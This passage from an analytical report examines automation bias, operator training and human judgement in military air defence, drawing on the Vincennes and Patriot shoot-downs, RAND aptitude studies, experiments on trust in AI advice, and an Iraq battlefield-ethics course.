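The crew relied on spoken reports instead of the recorded data. The captain's air adviser had a console that would have shown the climb at a glance, but he told investigators that he had "reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had used the computer's data as his only source. The error was not algorithm aversion, because the system made no recommendation for anyone to reject. Nor did the crew distrust their instruments in general, since the F-14 report began with a reading on a panel.

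The crew also had a misleading sense of what usually flew out of Bandar Abbas. That Sunday's timetable listed ten civilian flights from the airport, at six departure times, while F-14s had been flying one patrol a day. Before any transponder reading, then, a departing aircraft was several times more likely to be an airliner than an F-14, though Iran also kept older F-4 fighters there. But of the 150 challenges that American ships had issued over the previous month, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so anyone who judged by the challenges would have expected a fighter. The challenges were a poor sample of air traffic because the ships chose which aircraft to challenge.

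The gun battle made a fighter more likely than on an ordinary Sunday, because Iranian fighters had flown during a clash with the US Navy that April. It is hard to estimate the increase from one previous battle.

### What the rules of engagement allowed

The first public copy of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation report left out most of the rules of engagement, but a less heavily censored copy includes many of them. A ship had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and firing, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. If a potentially hostile aircraft kept coming after a warning, and the captain judged that an attack was imminent, he had a right and a responsibility to defend the ship. The orders also included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark in the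 Gulf the year before.

The rules required identification but gave the captain an exception that depended on his own judgement. They also made it hard for an aircraft to look innocent, because the orders described the most serious threat as a suicide attack by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment. A captain who took that literally could never clear an approaching airliner on the basis of its normal flight alone.

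The warning steps were also weaker than they looked. A briefing for ships entering the Gulf said that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on the military distress frequency, so the crew could infer nothing from silence there. If there was no reply by radio, the orders suggested locking on with missile-guidance radar. Military pilots can usually detect this, but airliners normally lack the equipment to do so. If an aircraft did not respond to the radar, its pilots were therefore either very determined to attack or unaware that anything was wrong.

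Fogarty found that Rogers had stayed within the rules and recommended leaving them as they were. But he proposed telling Iran that American ships would treat aircraft flying to or from Iran over the Gulf as harmless only above 25,000 feet. This rule would have been clear and easy to check on radar, but it would have put most of the burden on the airlines. Air traffic control had cleared Iran Air 655 to climb to only 14,000 feet for its short flight.

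### The same aircraft from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and shared tracking data with the Vincennes by radio link. The captain of the Sides, Commander David Carlson, heard that the aircraft was an F-14 and still judged it harmless. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he explains that the aircraft was climbing, slow and giving off no radar signals, and that there was no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship. Carlson hadn't worked out that it was an airliner, but asking whether it was behaving like an attacker proved more useful than trying to identify it.

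By the investigators' timeline, two of Carlson's crew on the Sides recognised the transponder code at about 9:51 as belonging to a flight that sailors associated with pilgrims to Mecca. They remembered telling the officer in charge of tactics, who didn't remember hearing it. Carlson learned of it only after the launch.

Rogers and Carlson were following the same aircraft at the same moment on similar data, so the comparison shows that the available data did not make the mistake unavoidable. But it isn't a fair test of the two men, and it doesn't show what Carlson would have done in Rogers's position. The aircraft was heading towards the Vincennes and would only pass by the Sides. Carlson was not in a gun battle, his ship wasn't lurching, and nobody was shouting at him that the aircraft was diving.

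Carlson was astonished when he heard Rogers announce that he would fire, and went through his own reasoning again. Then he remembered that Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team. He thought, "He must know something I don't know," and didn't call him. Carlson abandoned the right conclusion partly because the other ship was reputed to have better equipment. He has since accepted some responsibility for not speaking up.

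### What would have stopped the launch

The two senior officers who reviewed Fogarty's findings disagreed about which mistakes mattered. Crowe thought that neither the F-14 label nor the false descent had decided the outcome. Even without the label, he reasoned, the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy, closing and silent, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Rogers called that report one piece of information among many. Crist's view has some support, because Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles when he believed the aircraft was an F-14. But the aircraft was also nearing the point where waiting longer would have been dangerous if it had been an attacker.

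If the descent report did matter, several modest changes could have saved the airliner. Problems of skill, organisation and design all affected the same half-minute. The captain's air adviser could have looked at his console. The officer who might have checked the coordinator's reports was inexperienced and hadn't finished qualifying for the post. Rogers had rearranged the control room for the Gulf, which left this officer as little more than a console operator and made the air adviser act as a radio talker as well. The four large screens that the senior officers watched couldn't show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to look down at a smaller display.

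The larger dispute is about why the ship was in a battle at all. Crowe listed the gunboats among the problems Rogers couldn't control. Carlson publicly disagreed in 1989, and the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reports his claim that other crews had nicknamed the ship "Robo Cruiser". According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the ship's helicopter drew fire after flying closer to the gunboats than its orders allowed, and the Vincennes then chased the boats into Iranian waters. It cites Crowe's later testimony that the boats turned towards the cruiser at 9:42, a minute after Rogers had received permission to fire. Fogarty accepted that the boats had shown hostile intent, and the rules permitted pursuit into Iranian waters if an attacker remained an imminent threat.

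If the critics are right, the most important use of judgement that morning came before the airliner took off. A more cautious captain would have let the boats go, and he would probably have had none to chase if the helicopter pilot had kept to the four-mile limit. That limit was a number anyone could check, and it failed because the pilot didn't follow it.

The Pentagon punished nobody. Crist issued the air adviser a private letter of censure, but the defense secretary withdrew it on Crowe's recommendation.

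### How Patriot decides to fire

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on it for more than 35 years. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the radar and software detect and classify a target, but the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Under this report's definitions, Patriot in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, even with a crew watching the screen.

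The two modes differ most when the operator does nothing. If the operator is confused or distracted, a real missile may get through in semi-automatic mode, while a mistaken launch goes ahead in automatic mode.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything at that altitude on a path towards the United States would have been a target. Patriot works in lower and much busier skies, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles may all be present, and Hawley calls its automatic rules "brittle" because they work badly in ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode.

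That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used Patriot against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of the interception. The Army emerged from the war confident in the system, then reduced its crews' experience level and training. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned about over-reliance on automation in air defence. He also argued the point with the people who developed the system and its training, but did not persuade them.

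### The Tornado and the F/A-18

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado from its own coalition, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot crews had authority to fire at such missiles in self-defence. The crew had about a minute to decide, according to a British inquiry cited in Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*.

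Afterwards, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. This was a sensible improvisation, since Patriot offered few other ways to intervene in automatic mode. But the command to make a launcher ready now also removed the last barrier to firing.

About ten days after the first loss, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for a possible launch, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker looked for the non-existent target but found a US Navy F/A-18, and the missile killed the pilot.

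Automation bias explains less of the Patriot shoot-downs than it first seems to. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a wrong classification, but it is unclear what evidence they had against it in the minute available. In the second case, by Hawley's account, nobody meant to launch when the order went out. The director misunderstood how the system would respond to the order, and an operator who distrusted every track on the screen could have made the same mistake. An order to switch to semi-automatic before readying the launchers would have prevented it, as would a setting that kept the launchers ready without firing.

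Hawley counts these two shoot-downs among 11 engagements, or 18 percent. Ding gets three out of 12, or 25 percent, by including an incident between the two losses in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the radar. With so few engagements, one incident changes the percentage a lot. Both counts also leave out the aircraft that flew past safely, so neither percentage is the chance that Patriot would shoot at a friendly aircraft.

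### Crews who did as they were trained

An Army board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It found that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, which Patriot allows an operator to do. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crucial evidence looked clear to the board only once its members knew that the missile had hit an F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain what they had hit.

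Hawley argues that in both shoot-downs the crews trusted the system, as the Army had trained them to do. The board criticised training that stressed "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew could qualify by carrying out the right steps in the right order. Hawley points out that such training makes people brittle in the same way as the software, since both work well until they meet a case that nobody wrote a procedure for.

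This is evidence for the importance of people, but not for the idea that the Army had picked careless ones. A better-trained director might well have remembered the automatic mode. It is less clear that better training would have saved the Tornado. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but operators' training left this out. A crew who knew about it would at least have had a reason to doubt the label. They would still have needed some way to check it within a minute. (Hawley's argument concerns training and experience. Whether operators with higher aptitude do better is a separate matter, which a RAND study of Patriot operators examined.)

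Hawley is also less optimistic about training than his criticism of the Army suggests. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and at taking over suddenly when it isn't. Hawley says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for such a job. He still wants longer training built on difficult cases, and crews who stay in their posts long enough to learn when to trust the system. By 2017 the Army had added exercises in questioning the system's classifications but hadn't substantially lengthened the training. Similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script.

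After the second shoot-down, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot batteries did not fire again in that campaign and shot down no more friendly aircraft. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. The rule seemed successful partly because Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire.

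### Ding's explanation

Ding, a political scientist, thinks that most accounts of such accidents start too late. According to one established theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that are complex and leave little time to correct a fault. Another emphasises well-trained organisations that learn from their failures. Ding looks instead at how the armed forces buy software. In the traditional "waterfall" method, officials settle the requirements first, a contractor builds the system, and its users can't test it properly until near the end, when fundamental changes are too expensive.

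Ding expects this to cause accidents in three ways. Displays suit the specification more than the user. Developers miss dangers they would have found by watching people use the system. And when users report a danger, it stays in the system because a fix would be too late and too expensive. One of Ding's examples is from the 1991 Gulf War, when a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran. A timing error in the software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about it and had written a fix, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

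For the Vincennes, Ding's best evidence is an interview with Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier versions of such equipment in the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s he pressed for a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and ended up screaming at his boss about it, but RCA didn't add one. After the shoot-down, Crowe recommended that the Navy look at adding one. This is strong support for Ding because Jaffe made the argument more than a decade before the accident. RCA's managers had real objections, though, including limited screen space and doubts about whether the radar could measure changes in altitude reliably.

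The transponder panel is arguably an even better example. It kept querying the place the aircraft had left, in this case a busy airfield, unless the operator remembered to move the setting. Fogarty recommended making the panel follow the selected aircraft automatically. If it had done so in 1988, the crew would probably never have reported an F-14.

Another part of Ding's case is weaker. Early in the flight, the linked ships' computers changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131. Ding cites a naval officer's reconstruction in which Aegis then gave the old number to an American aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier. Crew members who asked for 4474 would have seen that aircraft's descent instead of the airliner's track. Fogarty found no sign that two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but someone could still have typed in the old one. His timeline shows an operator calling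 up 4474 for five seconds at 9:52, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 that the crew reported for the airliner. But it was at 11,900 feet, and the system dropped the track 40 seconds later, so it can't easily account for everything the crew remembered.

Ding's theory does not easily explain why the crew of the Sides, who had no Aegis displays, followed the climb correctly and why some of them recognised the code. On the Vincennes, the altitude was already on a screen in front of the air adviser. A better display would have made the mistake less likely, but someone would still have had to look at it. It also would not have changed the decision to chase the gunboats.

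Patriot fits the theory better in some respects. Crews and pilots knew that the system was poor at telling friends from enemies, and the problem had shown up in exercises. In 2005 a Pentagon advisory panel said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley and Ding both criticise the waterfall method, so they do not really disagree on this point. The Army Research Laboratory began its review as a study of operators' alertness and ended by warning against blaming operators too much.

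But user feedback would not have fixed everything. The original guidance against automatic mode was right, and the Army abandoned it years after Patriot entered service because users were pleased with how the system had performed in 1991. If a developer had asked them for feedback in 1992, many would presumably have wanted more automation. The warning came from a researcher who had read the literature on automation accidents, and the Army ignored him. Feedback therefore needs to include failures that users haven't experienced yet, and it is hard to learn about those by asking users what they want.

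Ding also describes a success. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force scheduled flights with software that its developers had built in short cycles with constant input from users. When the number of flights overloaded the software, the developers got it working properly within 12 hours. This shows how valuable close contact with users can be, but flight scheduling can tolerate an outage of several hours, while a Patriot crew had a minute to act. Comparing one success with three accidents also can't show how often waterfall software works without trouble.

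### What carries over to software that learns

Many of the problems in these cases had little to do with how the software reached its conclusions. With a system that has learned from data, operators can still forget a setting, the screen can still hide the most useful number, and the crew may still have practised only the easy cases. Hawley's advice that crews should learn from experience when to trust a system may be harder to follow with AI. Patriot's rules stayed the same until engineers rewrote them, but if a developer retrains a model every few months, its weaknesses can change, and what an operator has learned about when to doubt it may be out of date.

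Errors are also harder to investigate if nobody can trace how the software reached its answer, and even the Aegis record was incomplete. Fogarty's team could recover the data Aegis had recorded and many of the operators' button presses, but the tapes did not preserve the console actions of the captain, his air adviser or the tactical action officer, which mattered most.

A good modern classifier aboard the Vincennes might well have reported a probable airliner, because the stray Mode II signal never entered the Aegis tracking data it would have used. The crew would then have had advice to accept or reject, and it could have appeared on the large screens in front of Rogers. That advice wouldn't have settled the matter, because his orders warned that a suicide attacker might look just like an airliner, and a classifier can recognise an Airbus but not its pilot's intentions. A classifier would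 have helped even less in the F/A-18 case, where the radar was tracking a missile that didn't exist. Given only that track, it might have confirmed with great confidence that the target was a missile.

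## Tests of operators' aptitude, training and trust in machines

Simulators let hundreds of operators face the same attack, which comes close to rerunning a real event, such as the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003, with different crews.

### Patriot operators in simulated battles

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US armed forces, studied Patriot operators for the Army. In *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System Operators*, Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992) measured how 315 soldiers performed in simulated air battles on the Army's Patriot trainer. About two-thirds served in Patriot units and the rest were trainees. The researchers compared the results with each soldier's score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), a written test of verbal and mathematical skills that American recruits take on entry. The military sorts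 AFQT scores into categories, of which I, II and IIIA make up the top half.

Jennifer Kavanagh's 2005 review for RAND, *Determinants of Productivity for Military Personnel*, gives these results:

| AFQT category | I | II | IIIA | IIIB | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on defended sites (out of 28) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Enemy aircraft destroyed (out of 78) | 53 | 51 | 48 | 45 | 42 |
| Missiles used for 10 tactically correct kills | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 |

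Operators in the top category shot down 11 more aircraft than those in category IV and allowed four fewer hits. But an army can't fill every post from the top category. An improvement of one step, such as from IIIB to IIIA, is more realistic. Operators in IIIA shot down three more aircraft than those in IIIB and allowed one fewer hit.

Orvis and colleagues found that one step in aptitude did at least as much good as a year of experience or frequent training. The coefficients in the RAND review roughly illustrate this. In battles that mixed different kinds of defence, each extra percentile point on the test improved a soldier's protection of the sites by 0.012 standard deviations, and each extra month of experience improved it by 0.017. A step of 20 points therefore improved protection by 0.24 standard deviations, and a year of experience by 0.20. When soldiers defended an area, the step improved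 it by 0.18 and the year by only about 0.07. But in the battalion scenario, aptitude made no clear difference to protecting sites or saving missiles, although higher scorers still shot down more aircraft.

A fifth of a standard deviation is a small gap between two individuals. If results follow a bell curve, an operator from the lower of two neighbouring categories would still outperform one from the higher category about 44 percent of the time. The study is therefore a good reason for the Army to care about recruiting standards, but it is of little use in judging who is likely to have made a particular mistake.

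The table also doesn't count friendly aircraft shot down, which was the error Patriot crews made in 2003. These results can't show whether an operator who is quick to engage real targets would also be quick to engage a false one, or quick to notice that it is false.

### Teams, and the limits of better recruits

Most attacks depend on several people, so a force also needs to know whether one strong member is enough. In *Effect of Aptitude on the Performance of Army Communications Operators*, Winkler, Fernandez and Polich (1992) tested teams of three who had to get a communications system working and find faults in it. Eighty-four teams came from serving units and 240 had just finished training. According to the RAND review, a serving team with an average score in the middle of category IIIA had a 63 percent chance of getting the system working in time, compared with 47 percent for one with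 an average in the middle of IIIB. Each additional high scorer added about 8 percentage points, so a second or third strong member still helped.

Experience also mattered. Newly trained teams with an average score in category II succeeded 60 percent of the time, about as often as serving teams one category lower. Which operator held which post also seems to have mattered. The scores of the operators at the two ends of the link predicted whether a team got the system working, while the score of the relay operator between them was the best predictor of finding faults. The differences between posts could be partly chance, but they fit the experience of USS Vincennes, which had an inexperienced officer in a key post.

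Better recruits can't make up for a weapon that is too hard to use. Nelson, Schmitz and Promisel (1984), in *The Impact of Personnel Quality on STINGER Weapon System Performance*, studied a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile for the US Army. They calculated the weapon's effectiveness by multiplying the equipment's effectiveness by the chance that the gunner does every step correctly. For example, if the equipment works 60 percent of the time and the Army wants the weapon to succeed 50 percent of the time, gunners have to do every step correctly 83 percent of the time.

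Gunners in the field tests met the required standard in only 47 percent of the scenarios. Nelson and colleagues had no Armed Forces Qualification Test scores for these gunners but assumed they had scored in the top half, because the testers had selected them for their ability. Using data from an older missile, they estimated that gunners from the lower half, who made up about 78 percent of the Army's Stinger gunners, would fall short in every scenario. The estimate is rough, but if the assumption about the test gunners is right, even a force made up entirely of top-half gunners would have missed the standard in more than half of the scenarios. The Army would have needed more training, a simpler weapon, or both.

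Kavanagh also found that training accumulated over a career tended to affect performance more than recent practice did, which supports Hawley's case for keeping Patriot crews in their posts longer. But she warned that most of the research described the military of the 1980s. Automation since then could have made aptitude matter less, because software does more of the work, or matter more, because the cases left to people are the difficult ones.

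### How knowledge of AI affects trust in it

More recent experiments test whether people take a machine's advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After most answers, participants received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers. They also combined measures of each participant's knowledge of, familiarity with and experience with AI into a single score from 0 to 1.

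People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with some background, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

The fall in switching among the most knowledgeable people is less certain than the rise before it. The 16 percent appears to be the model's prediction for a perfect score, which nobody got. At the highest score anyone achieved, 0.86, the published coefficients imply about 19 percent, roughly the same as for the least knowledgeable people. The curve also counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Experts who switched less may have been better at spotting bad advice, or they may have ignored good advice too.

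### West Point cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants learned to recognise friendly and hostile aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures without a time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. Then they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, five easier and five harder.

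After each of these answers, the participant was randomly assigned to one of nine conditions. In eight of them, the participant received advice and could then keep or change the answer. These eight covered every combination of whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and right or wrong. In the ninth, the participant received no advice and moved on.

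Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using the easier pictures that came with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against what they saw.

| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as an adjusted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
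| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9 and 9.0 percent understate the problem because the AI was right in about half of these trials, which left no wrong advice to follow. The higher figures come from an analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, which also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. In that analysis, cadets followed wrong advice about one time in 12 and civilians more than one time in six.

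The figures for rejecting correct advice seem to include cases in which participants agreed with the AI. The study counted advice as followed only if the participant switched to it, so a cadet who gave the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and left the answer alone seems to have counted as rejecting the advice. Only about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials can have come with correct advice, so 229 real rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten pieces of good advice, which they almost certainly didn't. Kahn and colleagues interpret the figures as evidence that both groups were equally, and strongly, averse to algorithms. They concede that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer, but the apparent miscounting is a bigger problem for their interpretation.

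The published totals don't establish that cadets and civilians were equally averse to the advice. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right. If they did equally well on the easier timed pictures, they initially disagreed with correct advice in only about 60 trials and accepted it in about 30 of those. Civilians got 52 percent right in practice, which on the same assumption implies about 380 initial disagreements, and they accepted the advice in about 80. By this estimate, cadets took correct advice about half the time when they needed it, and civilians about a fifth of the time. The estimate is rough, since people probably did worse under time pressure and the cadets' figure depends on very few trials.

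### Why the cadets did better

The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than chance when there are only two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to defer to an adviser, especially a well-tested one. The cadets may therefore have resisted bad advice because they were better at recognising aircraft, or were trying harder, rather than because they were warier of machines. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five pictures give only a rough measure of skill.

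Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst, so the experiment may have measured people's willingness to take advice in general more than their trust in machines.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, which is the best sign that they were well calibrated. The description made almost no difference to how often the civilians switched.

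Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but say they can't prove it. Their analysis gives some reason to doubt that exposure to AI mattered, because after controlling for who was a cadet, knowledge of AI made no detectable difference to whether people followed wrong advice. Cadets also differed from the civilians before any training began. They had won places at a selective academy, 59 percent of them had a technical education compared with 36 percent of the civilians, and the civilians came from nine countries. A better test would randomly assign half of an intake to take the AI course before the experiment and half to take it afterwards.

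The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowing about technology and that the average person's knowledge of AI has probably changed little. But they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to greater exposure since 2022. Repeating the civilian survey would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether the time gap affected the comparison.

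It is unclear how well a 12-minute survey represents a targeting cell. The cadets received a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course marks, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Real pressure might make people more careful, or it might make them rely on the machine, as the time limit did in the Wharton research that Gupta describes.

Participants also had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. In targeting, software often proposes the target first, so an analyst may have no earlier answer to defend. If answering first protects people against bad advice, the experiment understates how common automation bias would be at work, and designers could reduce the bias by hiding the software's label until the analyst has entered one.

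The experiment couldn't test the other form of automation bias, in which someone misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. An air-defence operator who has learned to wait for the alarm may never look at a track the software missed. To measure that, researchers would need to give people an AI that usually raises alerts, withhold the alert during a real threat, and see who notices the threat.

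### Soldiers deciding whether to attack

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a military targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. The gap was larger when expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

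They describe the reluctance as algorithm aversion. Strictly, though, that term means rejecting correct advice, and a difference in approval rates can't show which strikes people should have approved. Extra caution about a machine's target when civilians are nearby may be good judgement. Similarly, if the added detail closed the gap by making people approve more of the software's targets, it helped only where the software was right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that some kinds of explanation make misplaced trust more likely.

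An Australian experiment had clearer right answers. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, gave 81 trainee officers control of a simulated remote gun protecting a patrol. In each of 12 video clips, a stranger approached or walked past, carrying an object such as a rifle, camera or phone. The trainees were allowed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those from object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong.

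The labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees were confident enough in what they could see to give the labels little weight. That is plausible when the rifle is visible on screen, but labels might have much more influence when a drone image is blurred or nobody can see what a building contains. The sample of 81 is too small to rule out a modest effect.

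Evidence about senior officers mostly concerns their attitudes. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that US service members generally questioned the merits of working with AI in an imagined war against a near-equal opponent. In an earlier survey, Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that cadets distinguished between AI on the battlefield and AI that advises leaders on strategy.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, examined trust in more detail by surveying officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated imaginary AI systems that varied at random in nine ways, including their purpose, their precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian casualties. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the most precise systems scored 0.11 higher than moderately precise ones. Systems that gathered intelligence scored 0.07 higher than systems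 that carried out strikes. Officers also trusted AI more when it operated under international regulation and kept some human control.

These preferences are sensible, and the officers were fairly consistent, giving the same answer 87 percent of the time when Lushenko repeated a scenario. But stated trust may be a poor guide to behaviour. In the West Point experiment, a person's attitude to AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong advice. An officer who says that AI needs close supervision might still approve its targets when tired, and nobody has yet tested the officers in Lushenko's survey on that kind of task.

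### Equal skill, different values

Two operators with the same AFQT score and the same ability to spot bad advice can still disagree about whether to fire, as the two in the white van example did. A simulator that counts aircraft destroyed would measure their skill but not this difference. A test with pictures of aircraft wouldn't measure it either, because it has a right answer and nobody gets hurt.

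In the Australian experiment, Dobos and colleagues used the word "ethical" but defined the correct choice as the one that the law and the rules of engagement required. They therefore measured how well trainees applied a rule, not what they would do where the rules left the choice to them. Lushenko's survey did ask officers to consider civilian deaths, but it measured how those deaths affected the officers' trust in a system, not how many deaths they would accept in a strike of their own.

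The Israeli experiment may come closest to measuring values. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study's tables show more strike approvals from personnel who felt vengeful towards the adversary, and from men and political conservatives. Even if that summary is accurate, the association wouldn't prove that reducing vengefulness would reduce approvals, because vengeful people may differ from others in many ways.

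Researchers could measure operators' values more directly by telling them the chance that a target is real, varying the number of civilians nearby, and recording the number at which each operator stops approving strikes. They could see whether a training course changes that number by testing operators before and after it, and testing a second group at the same times without the course.

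## Ethics training and limits on fire in Iraq and Afghanistan

During the war in Iraq, American commanders tried to change soldiers' values with a course on how to treat civilians, but they had no untrained group for comparison. In Afghanistan they changed the rules on when aircraft could bomb. The weapons in both wars were mostly conventional, so the evidence can't show how people behave when software picks the targets. It is still useful, because a force that relies on an operator's conscience or a written limit to restrain an AI-enabled weapon needs to know how well each works in war.

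### What soldiers in Iraq said about civilians

In 2006 an Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. It was the fourth such survey of the war and the first to ask about ethics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*. Only 47 percent of the soldiers and 38 percent of the marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, the Sun Journal reports. Misconduct was more common among troops under more stress. Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely as others to have hit or kicked a civilian, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

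*Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reprints soldiers' answers about their own conduct. Thirteen percent said they had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily, and 6 percent said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily. In the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official calls the soldiers' anger a normal reaction to seeing friends killed and says that those who had such thoughts did not go on to mistreat anyone, which the soldiers' answers make hard to believe.

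Only 44 percent said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. The others didn't all refuse, because the scale had a neutral answer. The low figure is still a problem for written rules as well as for values, since a force can't punish a violation that no witness reports.

### A course built on film clips

A survey in 2007 found almost the same rates of misconduct, and the Army still had no systematic training in battlefield ethics. The general in charge of one American division in Iraq then ordered a course of 60 to 90 minutes for all its soldiers. Unit leaders showed clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down* and used a script to lead a discussion of each. One discussion was about how to tell whether a child is an enemy fighter. Senior leaders taught the leaders directly below them, who taught the next level down, so soldiers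 were taught by someone whose orders they already followed.

Warner and colleagues studied the results in one brigade of about 3,500. Their "before" group was the 397 members who had answered the 2007 survey. Three to four months after the course, they invited 500 randomly chosen soldiers to answer the same questions, and 421 did. Both surveys were anonymous.

| Soldiers who said that they | Before | After | Statistically clear change? |
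|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% | Yes |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% | Yes |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% | No |
| Saw a comrade mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% | Yes |
| Were in a unit that "modified" the rules of engagement | 6.6% | 4.5% | No |
| Were in a unit that "ignored" the rules of engagement | 3.3% | 2.6% | No |
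| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person | 41.6% | 64.4% | Yes |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% | Yes |

These are large changes for such a short course, although more than a third of the soldiers still didn't agree that they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person. The questions about the rules of engagement are the closest to decisions about when to fire, and the answers to them showed no clear improvement. The survey could have missed an improvement, because only 13 soldiers before the course and 11 after it said their units ignored the rules. But the study gives little reason to think the course changed how soldiers used their weapons.

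All the figures are self-reported. Warner and colleagues argue that anonymity and the gap of several months make it unlikely that soldiers were just giving the approved answers. Anonymity reduces the fear of punishment, but it is less likely to stop soldiers from repeating what they remember their sergeant saying was the right answer.

The study also had no control group. Warner and colleagues could not run a randomised trial during the deployment, and the whole division took the course. A brigade from another division could still have served as a comparison.

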